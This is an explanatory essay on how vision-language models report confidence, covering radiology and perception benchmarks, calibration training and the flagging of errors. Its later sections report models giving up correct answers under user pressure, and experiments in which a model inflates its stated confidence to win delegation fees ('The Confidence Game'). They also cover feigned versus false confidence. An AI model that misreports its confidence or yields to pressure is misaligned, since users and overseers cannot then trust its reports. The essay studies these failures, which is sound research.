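Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. Guo and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not raise scores on everyday scenes and sometimes lowered them. Cropping the pictures to focus the model's attention made little difference. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, the largest group of errors also came from misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the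 image.

These error rates depend heavily on how the testers chose the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a draft question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. This makes models look less accurate than they are in ordinary use, and it can make them look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 95 percent confidence on each of 1,000 images and misreads 50. If a tester combines those 50 with 50 that the model read correctly, the model will be 95 percent confident on the resulting test but right only half the time.

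*HumanSightBench* reduces this problem by checking that people can answer each question, regardless of how models perform on it. The problem should fade in Humanity's First Exam as newer models replace the five that the testers used in May and June 2026. Google reports significant progress on the exam over the past six months.

Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, because they cause correct, confident answers to be marked wrong. These mistakes matter more as models improve. If a model seems to get 30 of 1,000 questions wrong and the key is wrong on 10 of those, a third of its apparent errors are not errors. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error in their trivia test by hand, which raised one model's measured accuracy from 86 to 91 percent and the other's from 88 to 92 percent.

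### Confidence in naming what is in a picture

WorldVQA, a benchmark from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3,500 questions that require a model to identify exactly what a picture shows. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, answering 47.4 percent of the questions correctly. Yet it stated a confidence of at least 95 percent on more than 85 percent of them.

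Gemini 3 Pro got 52.6 percent of the questions wrong, but it gave a confidence below 95 percent on fewer than 15 percent of all questions. Even if all of those less confident answers were wrong, a rule that flagged every answer below 95 percent confidence would have missed at least 71 percent of the model's errors.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the grading. A model that calls a Bichon Frise a "dog" gets no credit, although high confidence in that answer would be reasonable. The test also measures knowledge of rare species and objects, so a model can perceive a flower correctly and still misname it. But even the best-calibrated model, Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5, had a calibration error of 37.9 percent, too large for its stated confidence to be much use as a probability.

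Perception has improved quickly since Gemini 3 Pro was a leading model. The research group Epoch AI deliberately misassembled three pieces of IKEA furniture and gave models 60 photographs of them, along with the official instructions. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a Chinese news report, says that the best score for locating and describing the mistakes rose from 28 percent in November 2025 to 80 percent in September 2026. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models almost always reported a mistake, while earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI often reported none. A checker with either bias would be unreliable because it would flag nearly everything or too little.

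### Radiology with the option of saying "I don't know"

The first RadLE test gave models no way to express doubt in their final answer, even when their reasoning showed it. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 misdiagnosed as intussusception, where one part of the bowel slides into another. Its reasoning went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, then considered Crohn disease before returning to intussusception. A radiologist who saw only the diagnosis would have missed these signs of doubt.

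Gemini 3.0 Pro found the inflamed appendix and got the case right. On the full test, it scored 51 percent through its web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs through its API. GPT-5 had scored 30 percent two months earlier, and trainee radiologists scored 45 percent.

RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, scores both accuracy and confidence on 200 cases. The Decoder reports that a panel of radiologists earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, while the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, earned 758. The maximum works out at 10 points per case, so a fully confident answer gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, and "I don't know" scores zero.

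Claude Fable 5 led on points, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy and came close to the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led a third ranking, the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, what share of cases it handles and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Three hypothetical systems show how each ranking can have a different leader. For simplicity, they give every answer at full confidence, and a specialist correctly answers 75 percent of the cases they leave unanswered.

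| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 120 | 100 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 30 | 8 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 70 | 117 |
| Points | 400 | 700 | 670 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 60% | 77% | 90% |
| Cases right after the specialist's work | 120 | about 153 | about 163 |

System A is the most accurate because it always guesses, and some guesses are right. System B earns the most points. System C gives the fewest right answers, but patients do best with it as long as the specialist has time for 117 cases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 seems to have benefited from similar caution. The Decoder reports that its rate of false answers fell by nearly half because it declined to answer more often.

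According to the CRASH Lab, several other models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

A model can score well on RadLE 2.0 without being cautious enough for a hospital. Answering at full confidence raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Under Chow's rule, a hospital that considered a wrong diagnosis 20 times as bad as needing a specialist's check would want the model to answer only when it is more than 95 percent likely to be right.

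The scoring could also encourage models to overstate their confidence, depending on how many points the middle confidence levels carry. If half confidence halves the points gained or lost, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right expects 2 points at full confidence and 1 point at half confidence. It would therefore score best by claiming full confidence on every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

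### Answers that barely depend on the image

A model can also give a confident answer that has little to do with the part of the image in question. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* measures this by blurring that part. If the question is whether there is a spoon in the picture, an object detector looks for the spoon and a second program traces its outline. If the detector finds nothing, the whole picture is blurred. The researcher then compares the model's probabilities for its next token before and after the blur:

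VSI = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / p′(w))

Here p(w) is the original probability of token w and p′(w) is its probability after the blur. This visual sensitivity index (VSI) is zero if the blur changes nothing. On a yes-or-no question, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90 to 78 percent gives a VSI of about 0.05, and the paper counts anything below that as insensitive. Six open models fell below that threshold on 40 to 97 percent of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

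The models were still using the image. When the blur covered the whole picture, Qwen3-VL-8B's share of insensitive answers fell from about 42 to 6 percent. The model may have inferred the spoon from the rest of the kitchen or recognised its blurred shape.

Many insensitive answers are also correct. On a benchmark about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5 percent of its least sensitive fifth of answers and on none of its most sensitive fifth. On a benchmark about basic visual details, it was wrong more often on the most sensitive fifth (25 percent) than on the least sensitive fifth (15 percent).

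In the worst cases the paper shows, three models all answered the same six questions wrongly and gave their wrong answers a probability above 99 percent. Blurring the relevant region of the image made almost no difference to their answers. A rule that flags low-probability answers would have missed every one of these errors.

The probability a model gave its chosen answer predicted errors only weakly. Its median AUROC across the 18 combinations of model and perceptual benchmark was 0.60, and in three combinations it was slightly worse than chance. VSI alone was seldom better, though combining it with other signals gave the best result in seven cases. VSI did best on maths and science questions with one 32-billion-parameter model, reaching 0.85 and 0.87, but those figures come from only 34 and 46 questions. All six models are far smaller than the leading ones.

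Models from different families tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.40 across all pairs of models. A second model would therefore be insensitive on some of the same questions as the first.

Benchmark accuracy can hide this problem. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, progressively blurred the images in twelve benchmarks. A substantial share of answers from the three models tested stayed the same at every level of blur and still counted as correct. A model that answers this way could be well calibrated on ordinary kitchens, where the surroundings usually indicate what is on the counter, but confidently wrong when the counter holds something unusual.

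### Missing images and unanswerable questions

When a model is given no image, any visual detail in its answer must be invented, so testers do not need an expert to mark it. The leading models in the *Mirage* experiments usually invented such details. A detailed, confident description is therefore no evidence that the model has seen anything. This is more worrying than the risk of failed uploads, which a hospital can guard against with a few lines of ordinary code.

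Other tests use questions that have no valid answer. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai and colleagues (2025) altered multiple-choice questions by removing the correct option, replacing all the options with unrelated ones, or pairing the question with the wrong picture. Many models that did well on the original questions struggled to recognise that the altered ones were unanswerable. Kelly and colleagues also drew on questions with false premises when they designed their exam.

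A model that passed these tests could still fail at the harder task of recognizing that it has misread an image. If a model is asked about a scan of healthy kidneys and sees cysts in them, the question is still answerable, so there is no mismatch between the question and the image that could reveal the error.

### Why training can reward overconfidence

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that later training could undo this. The model's expected calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and suit human preferences.

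Researchers next tried asking models to state their confidence in words. Meyer and colleagues summarise work from 2023 in which stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities, and broader tests from 2024 in which models were systematically overconfident and wording had large effects. Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones are not always overconfident, at least on text. The two recent models that Meyer and colleagues tested on trivia had calibration errors of only 0.03 and 0.05 when they stated a confidence along with each answer. One of them, DeepSeek Flash, became underconfident when asked in a separate step, with an average stated confidence of 78 percent although 91 percent of its answers were right.

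*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains how ordinary grading encourages guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it declines, so guessing never lowers its expected score. On a question with four options, even a model that can make out nothing in the picture would average 0.25 points by guessing at random. Developers who train or select models by such scores favour the ones that always answer.

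Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 90 percent, an error costs 9 points, and the expected score for answering is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is positive only if p is above 0.9.

### Rewarding the true probability

A threshold gives a model a reason to decline when it should, but it does not reward an accurate estimate of its chance of error. A squared-error penalty, known as the Brier score, does. The model reports a confidence q and loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. Its expected loss is

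p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's reported confidence affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. If the model is 70 percent likely to be right, reporting 70 percent gives an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 100 percent raises the loss to 0.30, and reporting 50 percent raises it to 0.25.

The squaring is essential. Without it, the loss would be the distance between the report and the outcome, and the same model's expected loss would be 0.42 if it reported 70 percent but only 0.30 if it reported 100 percent.

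If the Brier penalty is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding 1 point for a right answer. If the model reports its true probability p of being right, its expected total is p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and report that answer's true probability.

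A 7-billion-parameter language model trained this way on questions that require combining facts from several passages had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only to answer correctly. The two were about equally accurate. On other sets of questions, the error fell by only about half, from 0.46 to 0.21. The model's AUROC on the original questions was only about 0.7, so it still gave many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

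These were text questions. *VL-Calibration* extends confidence training to images, but no reward can make a model report a difference it cannot detect. Suppose 100 X-rays produce the same internal representation and the model reads 90 correctly. The Brier penalty is then smallest if the model reports 90 percent confidence on all 100, including the ten it misread.

### From an average to a single flag

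A calibrated confidence of 90 percent describes a group of answers, but a radiologist has to decide about one scan. Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence on each of 100 scans, of which 80 are routine and 20 show metal implants. If it reads all the routine scans correctly and misreads half of those with implants, it is perfectly calibrated over the 100 scans, but its accuracy on scans with implants is only 50 percent.

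Testers could score the implants separately if they knew to look for them, but each group scored this way would need many cases. If a model answered 60 of RadLE's 200 cases at full confidence and got them all right, its true error rate on such answers could still be 5 percent, because a model with that error rate would get 60 in a row right about 1 time in 20. Testers would need about 3,000 confident answers without a mistake to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to the same standard.

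Results depend on the mix of cases too. Datta and colleagues chose difficult cases for the first RadLE test, and a model that is overconfident on those may be much better calibrated on a clinic's routine scans. A system can also do worse in use than in testing. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, three models' answer probabilities had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85 on questions about whether an object was present, but only 0.48 to 0.67 on the two other perceptual benchmarks, which include charts and visual illusions. On either of those two benchmarks, flagging LLaVA-1.5-7B's least confident answers would have caught no more errors than flagging answers at random.

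## Experiments on what a model's confidence and its response to correction depend on

To find out what a model's confidence depends on, researchers change one thing, such as the description of an image or a user's objection, and see whether the model's confidence or behaviour changes. Benchmarks don't show this, because they measure only how often confidence matches accuracy.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

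A single confidence score can't tell a person whether to check the image or the argument. In *VL-Calibration*, a model describes the image, reasons, answers, and then gives one score for its reading of the image and another for its reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

Φ = 2VR / (V + R)

V is the visual score and R is the reasoning score, both from 0 to 1. If V is 0.3 and R is 0.9, Φ is 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6, so a high reasoning score does little to make up for a low visual score.

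The model learns by trial and error from a reward with three parts. It gains a point for a right answer, and it loses points under a Brier penalty if its overall confidence is off. The third part is a similar penalty on V. This part was difficult to design because nobody had labelled the model's descriptions as right or wrong, so the training uses a substitute:

S = log D − log H

D measures how much the model's word probabilities change when random patches hide 80 percent of the image. H is the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when one word is much more probable than the others at each step. S is therefore high when the description depends on the image and H is low. Training moves V towards a rescaled version of S.

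But S measures certainty, so it can be high even when a description is false. For example, if a model mistakes a shadow for a fracture, hiding the shadow will change its description, which can produce a high S. On 1,500 descriptions, S separated those that Gemini 3 Pro judged correct from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.75, so it is a useful but fallible guide to correctness.

After training on 12,000 problems, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL did much better on 13 benchmarks:

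| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Trained with one confidence score | 70% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Trained with the full method | 73% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

A model that gave two scores but received no separate reward for the visual one had almost the same calibration error as the model with one score. Adding S to the reward lowered the error to 0.12. Most of the remaining improvement came from penalising wrong answers more heavily at the words where the model was visually least certain.

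The trained model's confidence also depended more on the images than the original model's did. When the researchers removed the pictures from a set of maths problems, the trained model's average confidence fell from 83 to 22 percent, while the original model's fell from 93 to 70 percent.

### Changing what the model has written

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested whether the trained models' confidence depends on their own descriptions and reasoning. The researchers replaced the description of the image, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the probabilities of the confidence scores changed. On four sets of maths problems, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's confidence stayed almost unchanged in 82 to 90 percent of comparisons, compared with about 40 percent for the original model.

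This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program that wrote the new descriptions was instructed to describe the image differently but stay consistent with it, and confidence should not change much between two accurate descriptions. The contrast was also much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter models, at 70 to 79 percent after training and 64 to 73 percent before.

In a second test, the researchers took a correct description and changed one detail, such as a number, a colour or a position. They made similar changes to the reasoning and to the answer, and calculated how much higher the model's confidence was with the correct version. They call this difference the trajectory-grounding score for pairs (TGS-pair). Averaged over the three kinds of error, it was 8.4 percentage points for the original 8-billion-parameter model and 6.5 points for the trained one. Models of both sizes responded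 least to errors in the description.

The original model's result is partly excusable because the false description came with the right answer, so high confidence in that answer was justified. This does not apply to the trained model, because the test used its visual score, which is supposed to rate the description. Some of the errors were hard to spot, though. In a sample of 400 pairs, another vision-language model identified the false description only 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

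The researchers also hid some or all of the model's description and reasoning from it while it produced its confidence. Hiding up to three quarters of the text lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. With everything hidden, the trained 8-billion-parameter model was 1.8 points more confident than with everything visible, while the original model was 7.9 points less confident. Both models still had access to the image, the question and the answer, so they could have judged the answer directly from those.

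Visible hesitation did not reliably lower confidence either. The trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57 percent of its responses. Its confidence changed by at most two points after about half of these phrases, and showed no general tendency to fall. Some rises in confidence are reasonable, since rechecking can settle a doubt. But in one example the original model hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer, and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

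These results are compatible with the trained 8-billion-parameter model's low average ECE of 0.081, because a model can be well calibrated without checking its work. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 easy problems right and 40 of 100 hard ones. If it reports 90 percent confidence on every easy problem and 40 percent on every hard one, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.77, about the same as the trained model's average. But its confidence is the same on the ten easy problems it got wrong as on the 90 it got right.

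A model that had learned which kinds of problem it usually solves might do worse on unfamiliar kinds. On two broader sets of visual questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.34 and 0.25. On GQA, one of these sets, errors planted in the text lowered the original model's confidence by 14 points and the trained model's by only 1. The main tests were largely mathematical. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently.

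### Whether models act on their confidence

A model must also act on its doubt for the doubt to be useful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,000 text-only multiple-choice trivia questions. They first had GPT-4o answer every question and recorded the probability it gave its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy. They then asked the same questions with an option to decline.

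GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. A 10-point rise in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence predicted its choices much better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did.

To test for a causal link, the researchers altered the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its activations on questions where it strongly preferred answering to declining and on questions where that preference was weak. When they added or subtracted this difference on new questions, the share the model declined varied from 7 to 67 percent. A statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of this effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how much confidence the model required before it answered. However, the researchers had defined the difference partly by the model's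 reluctance to decline, so it may have reflected more than confidence.

Finally, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds made the models decline more often, but the models did not apply them literally. At a threshold of 46 percent, GPT-4o still declined half the time when its confidence was 80 percent. Gemma seldom declined until the researchers reworded the instruction, choosing the most effective of 20 versions. An operator who sets a threshold would therefore need to measure how the model responds to it.

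Declining to answer also improved accuracy less than it could have. GPT-4o was right on 64 percent of all questions and on 69 percent of those it answered. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. By a rough calculation, keeping only its most confident 43 percent of answers would have raised accuracy above 90 percent. The instructions may have contributed to the shortfall, because they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

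These findings are compatible with the experiments with altered descriptions. Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence influences whether a model answers, while *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* shows that the written description has little influence on the confidence a model states. A model can act reliably on its confidence even if that confidence seldom reflects its perceptual errors. The trivia questions involved no images, and the models answered them without writing out any reasoning.

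The two studies also used different signals. The abstention experiments mainly used answer probabilities, which correlated weakly with stated confidence (about 0.3 to 0.4). Each signal helped predict when a model would decline to answer, though stated confidence was worse at identifying wrong answers.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that language models form a confidence value automatically while answering and retrieve it when asked. This suggests how stated confidence could influence behaviour without depending much on the written reasoning. The value seems to reflect how well the answer fits the question. If vision-language models work the same way, a plausible answer could receive high confidence even when the description contains an error, and the model could follow its confidence threshold correctly but still fail to flag the misreading.

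### How much weight models give an objection

When a person checks a model's answer and disagrees, the model can keep it or change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitude of cities. After a model chose between two answers, they told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that adviser was. They had invented the adviser, so they could vary its answer and stated accuracy freely. They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer.

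By Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should keep its answer if its confidence exceeds the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. If it is 80 percent confident and the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, its confidence should fall to 63 percent, which is still enough to keep the answer. Gemma 3 12B needed to be much more confident than this when it could not see its first answer:

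| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence above which Gemma should keep its answer | Confidence above which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, but Gemma usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its confidence in its own was above 77 percent. Overall, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by close to the right amount.

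Seeing its own first answer made Gemma less likely to change it. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85 percent of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39 percent if it was visible. With no advice, seeing the answer made it 21 points more confident than was justified. When the researchers showed Gemma an obviously wrong answer to an easy question and presented it as Gemma's own, the model usually changed it, so it was not simply copying the answer it saw.

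The same correction could therefore have different effects depending on how a person delivers it. A radiologist who objects in the same conversation would be arguing against an answer that is visible to the model. If she started a new conversation and gave only her own view, the model might accept it too readily. The experiments used text questions and older models, but people also dispute newer models' interpretations of images.

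### Giving up a correct reading

*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports that models give in to misleading users more readily when the input includes an image, and notes that models receive much less training on images than on text. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues tested five newer models on clocks, pathology images, maths problems with figures, and photographs meant to reveal social bias. They kept only the questions a model had answered correctly, then had a user insist on a wrong answer.

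Flatly asserting the wrong answer was the most effective way to change a model's answer. It succeeded in 31 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the least affected model, and 79 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, the most affected. Claims of authority were less effective on average. If the models were weighing evidence sensibly, a claim of expertise should have influenced them more than a bare assertion.

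The models were most easily swayed on the pathology images. When the user objected to its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 yielded in its reasoning 96 percent of the time. These were yes-or-no questions, and it had originally answered only 94 of 150 correctly. If it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 38 answers and guessed another 56 correctly. Giving up a guess is reasonable when someone disagrees, but a rate of 96 percent implies that it also gave up nearly all the answers it knew.

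Islam and colleagues then took questions on which a model had abandoned its correct answer under every kind of pressure, and restored the correct reasoning it had written before the user objected. They left the objection in place and asked for the final answer again. The model recovered 79 percent of its correct answers to maths problems but only 31 percent of those about pathology images. A correct written account of an image therefore did little to protect the answer. This resembles the earlier experiments, in which a false account did little to lower the model's confidence.

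This kind of failure is hard to measure. *To See or To Please* (2026) originally classified 76 percent of its cases as "visual sycophancy", in which a model goes along with a question despite lacking the visual evidence to answer it. A corrected version lowered this to 28 percent, because the original method had counted many explicit refusals as sycophancy, including statements that the image was completely black. The corrected results also show that more accurate models invent answers less often.

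Tests with only false objections also cannot show whether a model is correctable. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on such a test. But if a radiologist is right in 90 percent of her disagreements with that model, it will be right in at most 10 percent of those cases, while a model that always defers to her would be right in 90 percent.

Rabby and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, measured how often models changed their moral judgments of images, from wrong to right and from right to wrong, when a user disagreed without offering new evidence. Models that corrected more of their wrong judgments also abandoned more of their right ones. Making a model easier to correct may therefore make it easier to mislead, unless it can tell good objections from bad ones.

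### Signs of error inside the model

Some models can recognise their own misreadings when asked about individual objects. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, had small open models describe photographs and then asked about each object separately, with a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" The models rejected 44 to 62 percent of the objects they had invented. They did slightly worse if the question included their earlier description, which fits the finding that a model is more likely to keep its answer when it sees that answer again.

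The models again confirmed the other invented objects, with probabilities similar to those for real objects. A probe of the models' activations, trained without human labels, could still detect some of these silent errors. It placed 68 to 82 percent of them among the 35 percent of all mentioned objects that it rated riskiest, along with 17 to 29 percent of the real objects that the models had confirmed. If a model confirmed 1,000 real objects and 100 invented ones, flagging that group would catch about 75 of the invented ones and raise about 230 false alarms.

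Adding the probe to the separate questions gave a modest improvement. Qwen3-VL-8B invented 313 objects in its descriptions of 500 photographs, excluding scoring mistakes. When the system rejected roughly the riskiest fifth of all objects, 84 invented ones remained with the questions alone and 67 with the probe added. The combined method also removed fewer real objects, 47 compared with 58. It checks only objects the model mentions, so it could catch an invented cyst but not a missed one.

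Even a very accurate probe may detect something other than a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models arithmetic problems with mistakes planted in the early steps. A probe detected the planted mistakes with an AUROC above 0.98, but was close to chance at predicting whether they would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence was no better, since it clustered at two extreme values and answers at both were wrong about equally often.

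The value of a probe also depends on what it is compared with. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong error detector from information in language models' outputs, then added the models' activations. AUROC rose by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A probe can therefore perform well by itself and still add little to a good detector based on the output.

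## Games and experiments in which misreporting confidence pays

A model may not report its uncertainty if doing so is penalized. If a company charges for each scan its system reads without help, or rewards the system in training for finishing tasks alone, every flag lowers income or reward. This can lead to strategic miscalibration, in which a system reports a less accurate estimate of its chance of error than the one it has. The robot in the off-switch game had no such incentive because it shared the human's payoff.

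### Three causes of the same false report

Suppose three models misread the same X-ray and all report 95 percent confidence. They could have different reasons:

| Why the model reports 95 percent | Its own estimate | Its report if nothing depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no sign that it is wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Training gave it a confident manner | Possibly lower | Still 95% |
| A lower number would send the case to a radiologist | 60% | About 60% |

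A radiologist may see the same confidence score whether a model has missed its error or is hiding it, but the two problems need different remedies. A second sensor may help a model that cannot detect its error, but it does not stop a model from hiding one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish false confidence, a by-product of training, from feigned confidence, which a model selects to advance an objective. They treat the two as ends of a continuum and argue that researchers cannot tell them apart from the output alone. Researchers have to test whether the report changes when the incentive does, read the model's reasoning, or probe its activations.

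Asking the model about itself is less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared language models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour on nine tests and found a correlation of only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well.

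Training can also unintentionally make a model less likely to report its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times to combine four numbers into a target number. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, and the new training rewarded only correct solutions. The trained versions solved 34 to 49 percent of the problems, but reported anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. In another test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding, and the share of failures reported ranged from 19 to 85 percent.

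Feng and colleagues found the same instability in a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When training included no rule for using it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. Developers who want reliable flags therefore probably have to train for them explicitly.

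### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a user who decides whether to give each task to an AI agent. A completed task is worth r to her. She can do it herself at a cost of e in effort and always succeed, which leaves her with r − e. Or she can pay the agent a fee c, in which case it succeeds with probability p and she expects pr − c. Delegating is better when

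pr − c > r − e, or equivalently p > 1 − (e − c)/r

If r is 10, e is 4 and c is 1, she nets 6 by doing the task herself and 10p − 1 on average by delegating, so she should delegate only if the agent is more than 70 percent likely to succeed.

The agent collects its fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. Before each task, it privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. Honest agents report the truth, while strategic agents send whichever report earns them the most fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how often their tasks are easy. At first, the user knows only how likely each type of agent is, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule over two rounds. If she doesn't delegate a task, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

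Honest reporting by everyone is not an equilibrium (a state where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour). If the user expected honesty, she would take a report of high confidence as proof that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without losing reputation.

Such bluffing works only while enough agents are honest. In the experiments, the agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones, and the user needs a success rate of at least 60 percent to delegate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and strategic agents always report high confidence. If half the agents are honest, tasks reported with high confidence succeed 62 percent of the time, so the user still delegates. If only 30 percent are honest, the success rate falls to 56 percent and she stops using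 the agent.

In the first round, a strategic agent must also consider its reputation. A bluff on a hard task fails 85 percent of the time. If one failure would lose the agent the next fee, always bluffing is worthwhile only when the agent values the current fee at more than 85 percent of the next one. A more patient agent still bluffs sometimes, because if strategic agents never bluffed, the user would again blame failures on bad luck. An agent whose reputation can survive a failure always bluffs.

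An agent gains from reporting low confidence on an easy task only if the user trusts low reports at least as much as high ones. She would do that only if she believed that most agents are strategic and that they falsely report high confidence on hard tasks so often that a high report is a worse sign than a low one. An agent that earns money by being used is therefore more likely to overstate its confidence than to understate it.

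### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the agent in 100 situations with different user beliefs and different weights on the current round. When they told the model that its chance of success was 15 percent, it reported 85 percent in 56 percent of cases. When they told it that the chance was 85 percent, it reported this accurately 98 percent of the time. Its false reports were not errors of estimation, because they had given it the true probability.

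However, the prompt came close to instructing the model to misreport its confidence. It told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that a strategic agent's report need not match its true probability, and that it should maximise its total payoff. The experiment is good evidence that a model with this goal will misreport its confidence, but weak evidence that models acquire the goal in ordinary training. Arghal and colleagues argue that models might acquire it this way, citing earlier findings that training on human feedback can produce sycophancy and manipulation. A more direct test would be to tell the model about the fee without instructing it to maximise its payoff.

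The wording of the prompt also affected how much the model bluffed. With four other versions, it inflated its confidence on 62 to 86 percent of hard tasks. With a fifth, which did not explain what the user wanted, it often assumed that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth, so it claimed low confidence on easy tasks. The researchers left that version out of their results.

The same model then answered multiple-choice maths questions without being told how likely it was to be right. It answered each question twice, once in the game and once outside it.

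| | Outside the game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence in right answers minus that in wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

The model's overconfidence rose from about 10 to 19 percentage points, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. Stated confidence rose by only 3.5 points. For flagging errors, it matters more that the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the game, the model reported exactly 100 percent confidence for 56 percent of its answers, so a person could not use its confidence to decide which of those answers to check first.

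To estimate how much bluffing hurts users, Arghal and colleagues combined the bluffing rates from the first experiment with a simulated user. On average, the user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and a strategic agent bluffs on 56 percent of the hard ones, her losses slightly exceed her gains. Averaged over different mixtures of honest and strategic agents, a user who believed every report lost 68 percent of what she would have gained by delegating if all reports were honest.

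Knowing how often agents bluff would help her only a little. About 71 percent of the loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell from the report which tasks are hard. Both figures depend partly on the assumption that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. The experiment measured reports only in the first round.

The game also assumes that the user never fails and that the agent knows its chance of success. When a radiologist works with a vision system, the radiologist may make mistakes, and the system's estimate of its chance of success may be wrong.

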